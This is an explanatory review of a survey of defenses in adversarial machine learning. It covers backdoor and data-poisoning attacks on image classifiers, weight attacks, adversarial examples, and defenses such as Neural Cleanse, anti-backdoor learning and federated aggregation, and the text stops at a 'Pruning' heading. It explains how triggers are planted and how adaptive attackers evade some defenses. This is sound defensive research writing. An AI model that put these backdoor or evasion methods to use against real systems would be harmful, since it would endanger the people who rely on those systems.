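# The life-cycle survey of defenses in adversarial machine learning by Baoyuan Wu and colleagues

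## What the survey covers and how it sorts defenses

Adversarial machine learning studies attacks that make a learned model err in ways a person would not, and defenses against those attacks. Tekeste, Al-Hussaeni and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, trace the field to the mid-2000s, when researchers showed that small edits to a message could get it past a spam filter. Since about 2014, most of the work has been on deep neural networks, the layered models used in modern image recognition. New defenses appeared along with new attacks, but mostly in separate literatures, one for each kind of attack.

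Wu, Wei and colleagues (2023), in *Defenses in Adversarial Machine Learning*, tried to bring these literatures together. They cite five earlier reviews, two on attacks during training, one on attacks against installed models and two on attacks at the moment of use. Each review had its own categories, and readers could not simply combine them to judge how well a single system would withstand all these attacks. A defense that looked strong in one review might do nothing against the attacks in another. Wu and colleagues give the example of adversarial training, in which the developer trains the model on attacked inputs with the correct labels. This helps against inputs that an attacker alters at the moment of use, but may fail against an attacker who has tampered with the training data.

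Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2023) posted a companion survey on attacks, *Attacks in Adversarial Machine Learning*, in February 2023 and revised it in January 2024. Wu and colleagues posted the defense survey on 13 December 2023. It went online in IEEE Transactions on Pattern Analysis and Machine Intelligence on 17 September 2025 as Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), *Defenses in Adversarial Machine Learning*, with a new subtitle and the same ten names in a new order. The attack survey appeared in the May 2026 issue of the International Journal of Computer Vision as Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), *Attacks in Adversarial Machine Learning*. Their website for both surveys, *Adversarial Machine Learning*, has the same five stages as the 2023 defense survey and nearly the same tasks within them.

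### Three attacks on a traffic-sign classifier

Suppose a car maker collects photographs of traffic signs, trains a neural network to identify the signs, and installs the network on a chip in every car. The survey covers three kinds of attack on such a system.

In a backdoor attack, the attacker makes the network behave normally except on images that carry a particular pattern, the trigger. One way to do this is data poisoning, which means adding or altering training examples. For example, the attacker adds photographs of stop signs to the training data, each with a small yellow square in the corner and the label "speed limit". The network learns to read signs properly, but it also learns that a yellow square means "speed limit", which is the attacker's target label. It passes ordinary tests because no test image has a yellow square. The attacker can later put a yellow sticker on a real stop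 sign to make the network read it as "speed limit".

In a weight attack, the attacker changes the network's weights, the stored numbers that determine its outputs, without altering the photographs or the signs. This is often done by flipping a few bits in the chip's memory. In the simplest case, the network then misclassifies one chosen sign and classifies the rest as before.

An adversarial example requires no access to the training data and no change to the network. The attacker slightly alters the input at the moment of use (called inference), choosing the alteration so that the network's answer changes while a person still sees a stop sign. This can look much like a backdoor attack, since both may involve a sticker on the sign. But a backdoored network was trained to respond to the yellow square, whereas an adversarial example exploits a weakness that remains after ordinary training.

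In the attack survey, Wu and colleagues define the whole field by three conditions. *Stealthiness* means that the difference between the benign and the attacked image, or between the benign and the attacked weights, should be hard to notice. *Benign consistency* means that the model still agrees with people on ordinary inputs. *Adversarial inconsistency* means that it disagrees with people on the attacked ones. The attacker's problem is then to minimise a sum with one term for each condition:

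$$\underset{x_\varepsilon,\,w_\varepsilon}{\arg\min}\;\; \mathcal{S}(x_0,x_\varepsilon;w_0,w_\varepsilon)+\mathcal{C}(x_0,y_0;w_0,w_\varepsilon)+\mathcal{I}(x_\varepsilon,y_\varepsilon;w_0,w_\varepsilon)$$

Here $x_0$ is a clean image, $y_0$ its correct label and $w_0$ the weights of an honestly trained model. The subscript $\varepsilon$ marks the attacked versions, so $y_\varepsilon$ is the label the attacker wants. $\mathcal{S}$ measures how far the images or the weights have moved. $\mathcal{C}$ is a loss, a penalty that grows as the model gets clean images wrong. The name of the last term is a little confusing, because the attacker wants inconsistency but minimises $\mathcal{I}$. This is because $\mathcal{I}$ is also a loss, measured against the attacker's label, so it is small when the model predicts $y_\varepsilon$ and a person would disagree.

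The traffic-sign attacks use different parts of this sum. For an adversarial example, the weights stay fixed at $w_0$, so the attacker cannot affect $\mathcal{C}$ and it drops out. The attacker searches only for an image close to $x_0$ that the model assigns to $y_\varepsilon$. In the simplest weight attack, the attacker searches over $w_\varepsilon$ instead and stays stealthy by changing few weights or few bits. Here $\mathcal{C}$ matters a great deal, because a careless change would ruin the network's answers on every sign. A backdoor involves both altered images and altered weights, so all three terms count. An ordinary accuracy test is a poor check for backdoors because the attacker took care to preserve what it measures, which is clean accuracy, the share of unaltered inputs that the model classifies correctly.

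The formula is best treated as a common notation. The important details are in how each attack defines the terms, and the formula does not specify what the attacker can observe or change.

### The five stages

Wu and colleagues sort defenses first by the stage of the system's life at which the defender acts, then by goal. Earlier taxonomies mostly sorted them by goal.

At the *pre-training* stage the defender controls the training data and the network's design, or architecture. (For language models, pre-training is itself a long training run.) The car maker can search the photographs for poisoned ones, or choose a design that tends to resist adversarial examples. At the *training* stage the defender controls the training process, including the objective, the optimisation algorithm and the order of steps. The aim is to get a sound model from data that may be poisoned, or to make the model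 resistant to adversarial examples. A special case is federated learning, in which many cars would train on their own images and send only their updates to a central server. The defender works from the server, never sees the images, and has to cope with some cars that an attacker controls.

At the *post-training* stage, the defender has a finished model and a reason to distrust it, for example because the car maker bought it from a supplier. The defender often has a few clean images too. The threat is a backdoor, which the defender can try to detect and remove, and whose target label the defender can try to identify. At the *deployment* stage, the model is on a device in quantized form, with each weight rounded to fit in a few bits. The threat is a weight attack, and the defender can make the model more tolerant of flipped bits or give it a fingerprint to check later. At the *inference* stage,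 the model is processing inputs, and the defender can reject or try to repair an image that may contain a trigger or be an adversarial example. Some defenses look for a series of queries, since an attacker who cannot see inside the model may have to query it many times.

Wu and colleagues lay this out as fifteen combinations of attack and technique. An asterisk marks an optional input.

| Stage | Attack | Technique | What goes in | What comes out |
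|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | Adversarial examples | Robust architecture | Initial architecture | New architecture |
| Pre-training | Backdoor, by poisoned data | Poisoned-data detection | Training set | Cleaned set and suspicious set |
| Training | Adversarial examples | Adversarial training | Training set, architecture | Robust model |
| Training | Backdoor, by poisoned data | Secure centralized training | Poisoned training set, architecture | Clean model |
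| Training | Backdoor, by partial control of training | Secure decentralized training | Federated system, defender's server | Clean global model |
| Post-training | Backdoor | Backdoor detection | Trained model, reserved data* | Backdoored or clean |
| Post-training | Backdoor | Target-label prediction | Trained model, reserved data* | Target label or labels |
| Post-training | Backdoor | Mitigation or removal | Trained model, reserved data* | Clean model |
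| Deployment | Weight attack | Model enhancement | Quantized model, training set* | Model with higher fault tolerance |
| Deployment | Weight attack | Fingerprint | Quantized model, training set* | Model with fingerprint |
| Inference | Backdoor | Poisoned-input detection | Query, model* | Poisoned or clean |
| Inference | Backdoor | Robust prediction | Query, model* | Correct prediction |
| Inference | Adversarial examples | Adversarial-input detection | Query, model* | Adversarial or benign |
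| Inference | Adversarial examples | Denoising or purification | Query, model* | Purified input |
| Inference | Adversarial examples | Dynamic inference | Query or series of queries, model* | Answer with some randomness |

The survey covers image classification and draws on 238 references. It contains no experiments of its own and reports no results from other people's, so it has no figures for clean accuracy or attack success rate (the share of attacked inputs on which the attacker gets the intended output). Wu and colleagues say that their scheme makes it possible to compare defenses within a stage. Readers can use it to compare how defenses work, but not how well they work, such as which of two backdoor filters catches more poisoned data. Wu and colleagues have also released two benchmarks, BackdoorBench and BlackboxBench, which *Adversarial Machine Learning* presents as the place for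 such comparisons.

A short part of the survey covers uses of these methods outside defense. Backdoor removal can test how well a watermark in a model or data set survives erasure attempts. Wu and colleagues also cite work that applies adversarial training to privacy and to generalisation on data unlike the training set.

### Gaps and overlaps

In the table, backdoor defenses appear at four of the five stages, defenses against adversarial examples at three, and defenses against weight attacks at only one. Yet in the attack survey, Wu and colleagues place weight attacks at three stages: post-training, where the attacker edits the parameters of a finished model; deployment, where the attacker flips bits; and inference, where the damage shows.

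Because of this mismatch, an attack could go undetected at both the post-training and deployment stages. For example, the car maker's supplier might edit the finished network so that it misreads one particular sign, with no trigger involved. The post-training defenses in the table look for backdoors, and many of them work by reconstructing a trigger, which doesn't exist here. At deployment, the car maker adds a fingerprint to the already edited network, so every later check will confirm that nothing has changed.

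Wu and colleagues describe only four methods at the deployment stage, three that harden the model and one that uses a fingerprint. They refer readers to an earlier review for methods that detect weight changes of any kind. The gap is therefore partly due to what the survey leaves out, but it is hard to tell how much of it also reflects a lack of research.

The survey's table also has no post-training defense against adversarial examples, a gap the survey does not discuss. One candidate is formal verification, in which the defender takes a finished network and tries to prove that no change below a certain size can alter its answer on a given input. Verification takes a lot of computation and scales badly. Still, *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a 2025 report by Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues from the US standards agency NIST, counts it among three classes of defense against adversarial examples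 that have proven resilient, along with adversarial training and randomized smoothing (which takes the most likely answer over many noisy copies of the input). The survey's scheme has no row for verification, which returns a guarantee about a model, while most of the defenses it covers return a cleaned data set, a better model or a verdict on an input.

The survey lists some defenses in more than one place. Anti-backdoor learning, which picks out poisoned images by how quickly the model learns them, appears at the pre-training stage for its filter and at the training stage as a complete method. Neural Cleanse, which reconstructs the trigger for each label, appears in three places: as a detector of poisoned training images, as a way to find the target label, and as a way to remove the backdoor. This overlap isn't a flaw in itself, because published methods combine several steps and the scheme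 separates them.

The stage labels don't always match when a defense acts. ABL's filter is labeled "pre-training", but it monitors the loss during the early rounds of training. Some detectors in the same group examine a model's internal activations, so the model has to be trained first. Wu and colleagues also list D-BR under training, though it removes a backdoor from a model that has already been trained. The labels make more sense as a description of what the defender has than of when the defender acts. ABL's filter and D-BR both require the whole training set, so a defender with only a finished model and a handful of clean images can't use either. On this reading, the column of inputs is a better guide to the table than the column of stages.

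Even that reading fails at the inference stage. Wu and colleagues write that the defender there controls only the input samples, but some of the defenses they describe adjust the model in response to past queries or distort the confidence scores it returns. The stage therefore groups together quite different defenders. A car maker that runs its own network could make these changes, but a customer who only sends images to someone else's network could not.

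### NIST's taxonomy

The Vassilev and colleagues report, published in March 2025 as NIST AI 100-2, starts from the attacker. Its authors classify attacks by the type of AI system, the stage of learning, the attacker's goal, the attacker's capabilities and the attacker's knowledge, and they list defenses under the attack that each one is meant to counter. For predictive systems such as image classifiers they use just two stages, training and deployment. (Life-cycle schemes have no agreed number of stages: Tekeste and colleagues have four, including one for evaluation.)

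The survey's scheme matches NIST's well on backdoors but poorly on weight attacks. Vassilev and colleagues observe that backdoor attacks are the only ones in the literature that require control of both training data and test data, which is why defenses against them appear throughout the life cycle in the table above. NIST's taxonomy of attacks on predictive systems lacks the stage where the survey places weight attacks, and it has no separate class for bit flips in an installed model. It classes direct changes to a trained model as "model poisoning", a training-stage attack, and mentions Rowhammer, a technique for disturbing bits in memory by repeatedly accessing neighbouring rows, as a means of stealing a model.

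NIST's report has a much wider scope than the survey. Vassilev and colleagues cover attacks on availability, which make a system useless to everybody, and attacks on privacy, which extract facts about the training data or the model. They also discuss generative AI at length. Wu and colleagues mention availability and confidentiality in their introduction, but they organise only attacks that cause wrong predictions.

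The attacker's knowledge is the most important difference between attacks when judging a defense. Vassilev and colleagues separate white-box attacks, in which the attacker has full knowledge of the system, from black-box attacks, in which the attacker may have only the answers to queries. They classify adaptive attacks, which are designed with knowledge of the defense in place, as white-box. If the car maker blurs each camera image to remove fine-grained noise, an ordinary adversarial example may well fail, but an attacker who knows about the blur will look for a smooth pattern that survives it. Vassilev and colleagues cite one group of researchers who defeated 13 published defenses with adaptive attacks, and they want new defenses tested the same way. The survey's table has columns for what the defender receives and what the defender gets back, but none for what the attacker knows about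 the defense.

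## Defenses before and during training

Before training, the car maker in the traffic-sign example can adjust the network's design and clean the training photographs. Most research on design concerns adversarial examples, while most research on data cleaning concerns backdoors.

### Robust architectures

Two networks trained on the same data in the same way can differ widely in how well they withstand adversarial examples. Wu and colleagues attribute this to differences in capacity and structure. Larger networks tend to be more robust, and adding either depth or width helps. Some studies cited in the survey also report a best ratio of depth to width.

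Smooth activation functions also help. An activation function is the nonlinear step between a network's layers. The usual choice, ReLU, turns every negative number into zero, so its graph has a sharp corner. Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues (2024) explain in *MeanSparse* that this corner hinders adversarial training because it makes adversarial examples harder to construct.

Neural architecture search automates these choices by trying many designs and keeping the best. Some searches measure each candidate's robustness directly. Others use an indirect sign of robustness, such as a smooth loss or a low Lipschitz constant (the most a network's output can change per unit of change in its input).

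Unlike the other design choices, a known Lipschitz constant can also provide a guarantee. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) describes networks in which no layer can amplify a change, so the constant $L$ of the whole network is at most 1. If the top score exceeds the next one by a margin $M$, no change to the image of Euclidean length up to $M/(\sqrt{2}\,L)$ can alter the answer. With $L=1$ and a margin of 0.5, this limit is about 0.35. Calculating it takes a single pass through the network. But the guarantee covers only the answer's stability, so it can also apply to a wrong answer, such as a misread stop sign.

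Wu and colleagues cite conflicting findings on the robustness of vision transformers, which divide an image into patches and use a mechanism called attention to relate them to one another. Older convolutional networks instead slide small filters across the image. Two studies found transformers more robust than convolutional networks overall, but easier to fool by altering one area of the image, as a sticker does. Bai and colleagues, however, found that transformers withstand such local changes well.

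Newer results suggest that design matters less than the first two studies implied, at least when the training is similar. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (Huang, Chen and Lin, 2026) reports scores for both kinds of network under much the same adversarial training, some of them from earlier work. The scores are for robust accuracy, the share of images that a network still classifies correctly under attack. The attack is AutoAttack, the set of white-box and black-box attacks that the public leaderboard *RobustBench* uses. CIFAR-10 is a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, and ImageNet is a larger and harder collection.

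| Test | Convolutional network | Vision transformer |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 20 million synthetic training images | 67.31% | 66.41% |
| CIFAR-10, 50 million synthetic training images | 70.69% | 71.31% |
| ImageNet, 4 million synthetic training images | 54.34% | 54.88% |
| Same ImageNet networks, against a kind of change absent from training | 43.54% | 50.75% |

In each of the first three rows, the scores differ by less than one point, and the transformer leads in only some of them. It has a clear lead in the last row, but none of these tests involves stickers, so they don't settle the original dispute. Transformers also have a drawback for anyone who wants a guarantee. Standard attention has no finite Lipschitz constant, and Brau and colleagues know of no transformer with guarantees comparable to those of convolutional networks.

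### Finding poisoned images

Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018), in *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*, tested their method on nearly the same attack that the car maker faces, with a sticky note on the stop signs instead of the yellow square. A network trained on these photographs gives the same answer for a real speed limit sign and a poisoned stop sign, but it responds to features of a speed limit sign in the first case and to features of a stop sign plus a note in the second. This difference should appear in the activations, the numbers that the network computes on the way to an answer.

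The method works as follows:

1. Train a network on the untrusted data, including any poison.
2. Run every training image through it and record the activations of the last hidden layer.
3. Group these records by class, so that all the "speed limit" images are together.
4. Reduce each record to a few numbers with independent component analysis, because distances become less informative in very many dimensions.
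5. Split each class into two clusters with k-means, which assigns each record to the nearer of two centers.

In Chen and colleagues' experiments, k-means put over 99% of the poisoned images in a different cluster from the clean ones. But k-means always returns two clusters, even for a clean class, so the defender still has to decide whether either one is poisoned. The simplest check is to compare the clusters' sizes. Clean classes tended to split about evenly, whereas a class with 15% poison should split roughly 15 to 85. The defender can also compute a silhouette score, which measures how well two clusters fit the data. Chen and colleagues suggest a threshold between 0.10 and 0.15 when the defender has no trusted data to calibrate it. The slowest check is to train a new network without the suspicious cluster and use it to classify the removed images. If it classifies most of the "speed limit"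 images as stop signs, they are probably poisoned, and the defender also learns which class they came from.

The method depends on clean and poisoned images separating. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) notes that they separate poorly when the trigger is subtle, such as a single altered pixel on CIFAR-10 images. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) describes a harder test, which used triggers that researchers had found in normally trained networks. The silhouette scores of clean sets overlapped with those of sets containing triggered images, and many clean sets looked more suspicious than the triggered ones. This is weaker evidence against the method's original use, because nobody had planted those triggers in the training data.

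Other detection methods change the model and measure how its predictions or losses respond, without needing its activations. In confusion training, which Wu and colleagues describe, the defender retrains a backdoored network on clean images with random labels. This disrupts what the network has learned about signs, but not the link between the yellow square and "speed limit". If the network still predicts an image's given label, that image is therefore likely to be poisoned. Another method adds noise during training to limit the influence of any single image (a technique from differential privacy), so the network learns the common patterns but not the rare poisoned ones. These approaches may work better on subtle triggers, since a trigger has to affect predictions to be useful to the attacker. However, confusion training requires some clean images, which activation clustering does not.

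### Adversarial training

Removing poisoned images doesn't stop adversarial examples. The main defense against them at this stage is adversarial training, whose general form Wu and colleagues write as

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\in\mathcal{D}}\left[\mathcal{L}_1(f_\theta(x),y)+\lambda\max_{\epsilon\in\mathcal{S}}\mathcal{L}_2(f_\theta(x+\epsilon),y)\right]$$

Here $f_\theta$ is the network with weights $\theta$, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over images $x$ and labels $y$ in the training data $\mathcal{D}$. The first loss, $\mathcal{L}_1$, penalises mistakes on clean images. The second, $\mathcal{L}_2$, penalises mistakes after the worst change $\epsilon$ from the set $\mathcal{S}$ of allowed changes. The number $\lambda$ sets how much the second loss counts. To train the network, the developer therefore also solves the attacker's problem, finding the most harmful change for any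 given weights before adjusting the weights to make it less harmful.

A linear classifier with two inputs shows how the inner maximum works. Its weights are $w=(1,-2)$, and it answers "positive" when the score $w\cdot x$ is above zero. The input $x=(0.5,\,0.1)$ is truly positive, and its score is $0.5-0.2=0.3$, so the classifier is right. Suppose an attacker can change each coordinate by at most 0.15. The best attack lowers the first coordinate, which has a positive weight, and raises the second, which has a negative weight. This gives $(0.35,\,0.25)$ and a score of $0.35-0.5=-0.15$, so the classifier is now wrong. In general, a bound of $b$ per coordinate lets the attacker lower the score by up to $b$ times the sum of the absolute weights, here $0.15\times 3=0.45$. Any bound above 0.1 is enough to change this answer.

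Deep networks have no such shortcut, so developers usually approximate the maximum with projected gradient descent. At each step, they compute which direction raises the loss for each pixel, move the pixel slightly that way, and pull it back if it goes beyond the bound. Huang and colleagues use ten steps of 2/255 and a bound of 8/255 on CIFAR-10, where pixel values run from 0 to 1. These steps may miss the worst change, so adversarial training provides no guarantee, and developers can only test the finished network with the attacks they know.

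One of the two main difficulties that Wu and colleagues name is making a network robust to attacks absent from its training. For example, a large convolutional network trained on changes of up to 8/255 per pixel scored 69.78% in Huang and colleagues' comparison when the limit was instead on the total length of the change. The best RobustBench score under that limit was 84.97% in 2024, before Amini and colleagues raised it to 87.28%.

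One remedy is adversarial weight perturbation. At each step, the developer finds a small change to the weights that raises the loss, then updates the network to keep the loss low despite that change. This favors flat regions, where small weight changes have little effect on the loss and networks tend to hold up better on new attacked images. TRADES, another widely used method, revises the training objective to balance accuracy on clean and attacked images. More data also helps a great deal. In Huang and colleagues' comparison, a network trained without synthetic images reached 55.27% on CIFAR-10, while a similar one with 20 million synthetic images and much longer training reached 67.31%.

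The other difficulty is the amount of computation required. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, estimate that the usual ten-step attack makes each training iteration take nine times as much computation. "Free" adversarial training reduces this by using the same gradient calculation to update both the weights and the attacked image. Single-step training replaces the ten steps with one, from a random starting point. It can cause catastrophic overfitting, in which the network learns to resist the one-step attack but suddenly loses its resistance to stronger ones. *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (2026) reports a fast method that collapsed in half of its runs. With an added safeguard, none of four runs collapsed, and average robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 50.45%.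 In the paper's comparison, only a multi-step method that used several times as much computation did better.

### The best scores on CIFAR-10 and their limits

In *VanillaBench*, a July 2026 analysis of RobustBench, Bunzel reports that the best robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 is 75.28% under AutoAttack, with each pixel value changed by at most 8/255, about 3% of its range. An attacker can therefore still make the network misclassify about a quarter of the test images with changes that are usually hard to see. Progress has slowed. In *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness*, Debenedetti, Wan and colleagues (2023) found that the best score rose from 44% to 71% in about six years, and it has risen about four points since then.

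Adversarial training alone accounts for 73.71 percentage points of the record, the score of a network that Bartoldson and colleagues trained on 500 million samples. Amini and colleagues then modified the trained network by replacing values close to the average with the average itself before each activation function, which removes small variations that an attacker could exploit. This is a post-training defense against adversarial examples, a category that the survey's table lacks. The result calls for some caution, because the replacement step has a zero gradient near the average and may simply make adversarial examples harder for gradient-based attacks to find. AutoAttack's black-box attacks partly guard against this, but an adaptive attack would be a better test.

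Making a network robust also lowers its accuracy on unaltered images. The record network classifies 93.6% of them correctly, against 99.5% for the best ordinary classifier, so it makes about 13 times as many errors. Part of the gap comes from the network's design, since Bunzel lists ordinary networks of related designs at only 95% to 96%.

More computation is unlikely to close the gap in robustness. Bartoldson and colleagues fitted a formula to hundreds of training runs that differed in network size and in the amount and quality of data. The formula predicts that robust accuracy will level off near 90%. Reaching that level would take about $10^{30}$ operations, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading chips of the time. Their experiments used a little over $10^{22}$ operations in total. Because the estimate extrapolates across nearly eight orders of magnitude, the exact figure is much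 less certain than the conclusion that scale alone is impractical.

People score about 90% rather than 100% because some attacked images no longer show what their label says. Three members of the research team classified the 2,629 attacked images that had fooled their best network. Their average accuracy was 90.46%, assuming that people would classify all the other test images correctly. The team used these answers and those of the AI model GPT-4 to judge 727 of the images invalid, and excluding those images raises the network's score to 79.49%. Three people from one team are a small sample, and the attacks targeted the network rather than people. Still, it seems clear that part of the remaining error comes from a flaw in the benchmark.

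### Training on poisoned data

If the car maker suspects that some of its photographs are poisoned, it can still try to train a clean network on them. Two methods from the early 2020s do this by treating suspicious images differently during training.

Li, Koren and colleagues (2021) based *Anti-Backdoor Learning* on how quickly networks learn a trigger. Learning that a yellow square means "speed limit", for example, is much easier than learning what speed limit signs look like. They poisoned 10% of the CIFAR-10 training images with each of nine attacks. For six of the attacks, the average loss on poisoned images was almost zero after two passes through the data, while the loss on clean images fell steadily.

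Deleting the images with the lowest early loss can leave enough poisoned images for an attack to succeed, because some keep a high loss and certain attacks need only 50 or 100. ABL therefore first widens the gap in loss between clean and poisoned images. Whenever an image's loss falls below 0.5, the training rule reverses and pushes it back up. Clean images tend to stay around this threshold, but the network learns the poisoned ones so quickly that their loss still drops below it. The defender then sets aside the 1% of images with the lowest loss. For the rest of training, the network minimises its loss on the other 99% and maximises it on this 1%, which breaks the link between the trigger and the target label.

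Li and colleagues tested ABL against ten attacks. They reported clean accuracy close to that of training on clean data, and attack success close to random guessing. Setting aside 1% of the images was enough even when half the training images were poisoned. An attacker could respond with a trigger that the network learns slowly, and two of the nine attacks in the first experiment already slowed learning somewhat. Li and colleagues reply that such a trigger would be weaker or would require more poisoned images. ABL also sets aside 1% of the images even if none are poisoned, in which case the network unlearns some clean images.

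*Backdoor Defense via Decoupling the Training Process* (2022) introduced DBD, which trains a network in three phases. In the first, the network learns visual features from unlabeled images. Strong random alterations to the images damage the trigger, and there is no target label to connect it to. In the second, the defender freezes the learned features and uses the labels to train only a simple classifier on top. In the third, the defender removes the labels of suspicious images and fine-tunes the whole network.

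DBD treats a high loss as suspicious, while ABL looks for a low one. ABL's network has learned the trigger, so it easily fits a poisoned photograph of a stop sign. DBD's features barely capture the trigger, so the same photograph looks like a stop sign with the wrong label.

A more recent approach lets the network learn the trigger in a separate part of the model. Wu and colleagues describe an early version that adds a "honeypot" to the first layers, where networks pick up backdoors quickly. *Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling* (2026) uses a decoy branch alongside the main network. In a CIFAR-10 test, the attack success rate fell to 0% in the main branch and stayed at 100% in the decoy. In most cases, the defense failed when the researchers enforced the separation only on the features or only on the predictions.

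### Federated learning

In federated learning, the server merges the cars' changes to the weights without ever seeing their photographs. The defender there can't cluster activations or track the loss of each image, and has to judge the updates themselves. Wu and colleagues describe most of these defenses with one formula:

$$\Delta\theta=\sum_{i=1}^{n} c_i\,\eta_i\odot\tau(\Delta\theta_i)$$

Here $\Delta\theta_i$ is the update from client $i$ (one car), and $\Delta\theta$ is the merged update. The weight $c_i$ sets how much the client counts, $\eta_i$ holds the learning rates, and $\tau$ is any processing the server applies first. The symbol $\odot$ means entry-by-entry multiplication, so each parameter in the network can have its own learning rate.

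Suppose three cars send updates of 0.1, 0.1 and 5 for a single weight, and an attacker controls the third. The plain average is 1.73, far from the 0.1 that both honest cars sent. Each of the three families of defense changes a different part of the formula.

Malicious client detection sets $c_i$ to zero for suspicious clients. If the server drops the third car, the average is 0.1. FLAME, for example, clusters the updates and rejects those that point in a very different direction from the majority.

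The second family of defenses uses $\tau$ to modify the updates. If the server clips each update at 0.2, the average is about 0.13. The server doesn't have to identify the attacker, but an attacker who knows the limit can send exactly 0.2 every round and keep pushing the weight in the same direction. Some methods also add a little random noise to weaken what remains of the backdoor.

The third family adjusts the learning rates $\eta_i$. The robust learning rate method counts the signs of the updates for each weight. If enough clients agree on a direction, the weight moves that way; otherwise it moves the opposite way. In this example all three updates are positive, so the method would not block the update of 5. It works better when the attacker tries to move a weight in the opposite direction from the honest clients' updates.

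These defenses rest on conflicting assumptions about what malicious updates look like. FLAME treats updates that differ from the rest as suspicious. FoolsGold reduces the influence of clients whose past updates are too similar to one another, as they might be if one attacker controlled several clients. Another method, for attacks late in training, treats an update as suspicious if it points in almost the same direction as the merged one. An attacker who knows which rule is in use can try to avoid the pattern it flags.

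Wu and colleagues cite later studies that found this sort of weakness. One group reported that no single measure of suspicion catches all kinds of malicious update, so it combined several. Another objected that earlier defenses assume an attacker whose strategy never changes, and developed FedGame. In FedGame, the server tries to reconstruct the trigger and the target label. It then tests how often each client's model assigns images with that trigger to that label, and gives less weight in the merged update to the clients whose models do so most often.

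## Defenses after training, on the device and at inference

A car maker that buys a finished network can check it for a backdoor, identify the target label and try to remove the backdoor, often with only a few clean images.

### Neural Cleanse

Wang, Yao and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Cleanse*, designed a method for all three tasks, based on the idea that a trigger acts as a shortcut. In a backdoored network, a small yellow square turns any sign into "speed limit", while turning every sign into "yield" takes a much larger change. The defender therefore looks for a label that is unusually easy to reach:

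1. Pick a label and search for the smallest patch that makes the network assign almost every clean image to it.
2. Repeat the search for every other label.
3. Compare the sizes of the patches and flag any label whose patch is far smaller than the rest.
4. Retrain the network on images that carry the flagged patch but keep their correct labels.

A patch has a pattern of colors, $\Delta$, and a mask, $m$, which sets how strongly the pattern covers each pixel, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (completely). The patch's size is the sum of the mask's values. The search minimises the network's error, measured against the chosen label, plus a penalty on the patch's size. It adjusts the penalty so that the patch makes the network predict the chosen label for more than 99% of the images.

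Suppose a network has ten labels, and their patches have sizes 15, 90, 94, 96, 98, 100, 102, 104, 106 and 110. The median size is 99. The distances from it are 84, 9, 5, 3, 1, 1, 3, 5, 7 and 11, with a median of 5. A label's anomaly index is its distance divided by 1.4826 times the median distance. (The constant puts the index on the scale of standard deviations if the sizes follow a normal distribution.) The first label's index is $84/(1.4826\times 5)\approx 11.3$, far above the threshold of 2, while the label with size 90 has an index of only 1.2.

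Wang and colleagues tested six backdoored networks that recognized digits, traffic signs or faces. The index was above 3 for all six and below 2 for their clean counterparts, but in a face network with 1,283 labels, the method also flagged 23 clean labels. Retraining the traffic-sign network with the patch reduced the attack success rate from 97.4% to 0.14% and clean accuracy from 96.5% to 92.9%. Retraining on clean images without the patch left the attack success rate at 95.7%.

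The reconstructed patch doesn't have to match the real trigger. In two of the face networks, it was in a different place and six to eleven times smaller. Retraining still worked on both, but removing the neurons that responded to the patch did not work well on one of them. After the removal, attacks on that network succeeded 10% of the time with the reconstructed patch but 87% of the time with the original trigger.

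Wang and colleagues also looked for cases where detection fails. On traffic-sign images of 32 by 32 pixels, triggers larger than 14 by 14 pixels were missed because the patches found for backdoored labels were as large as those for clean labels. Detection also became unreliable when more than 8 of the 43 labels had backdoors, since a small patch was then no longer unusual. To find a trigger that works only on stop signs, the defender has to search every pair of original and target labels, which means 1,806 searches instead of 43.

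Later work found further weaknesses in Neural Cleanse. According to *Pick your Poison* (2023), its search can get stuck on a poor solution and miss the kind of trigger it was designed to find. It can also flag an ordinary feature as a trigger. On CIFAR-10, the patch it produced for "airplane" looked like an airplane. *BadEncoder* (2021) describes an attack on an image encoder, the part of a model that turns images into features. Developers often download an encoder and train their own classifier on top. Neural Cleanse detected none of the classifiers built on the backdoored encoders, because the anomaly index stayed below 2 for all of them. Researchers still test new attacks against Neural Cleanse, as in *Poison-then-Hide* (2026).

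### The formula for removing backdoors

Wu and colleagues give a standard formula for methods that remove a backdoor by adjusting the weights:

$$\min_{\theta,\,m,\,\Delta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\in\mathcal{D}}\;\mathcal{L}\big(f(A(x,m,\Delta),\theta),\,y\big)$$

$A$ places the patch on the image $x$, and $\theta$ denotes the network's weights. As printed, the formula minimises over both the patch and the weights, which can't be right if $y$ is the correct label. Suppose the loss is 0.1 without a patch and 6 with the yellow square. Minimising over the patch would then result in no patch, so the network would never learn to ignore the yellow square.

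Neural Cleanse does minimise a loss when it searches for a patch, but it measures that loss against the suspected target label. Retraining with correct labels is a separate step. Zeng, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Unlearning of Backdoors via Implicit Hypergradient*, instead combine the two steps in one formula:

$$\min_{\theta}\;\max_{\|\delta\|\le C}\;\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}L\big(f_\theta(x_i+\delta),\,y_i\big)$$

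The inner maximization finds the trigger $\delta$, of size at most $C$, that most damages the model's ability to predict the correct labels. The outer minimization then adjusts the weights to limit that damage. This resembles adversarial training, except that all images share the same $\delta$. The defender doesn't need to know the target label or assume that only a few labels have backdoors.

Alternating between the two problems, as in adversarial training, gave erratic results over 20 runs. Zeng and colleagues' method, I-BAU, also accounts for how the worst trigger shifts as the weights change. With only 100 clean images, I-BAU remained effective, while all the methods they compared it with failed.

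### Pruning

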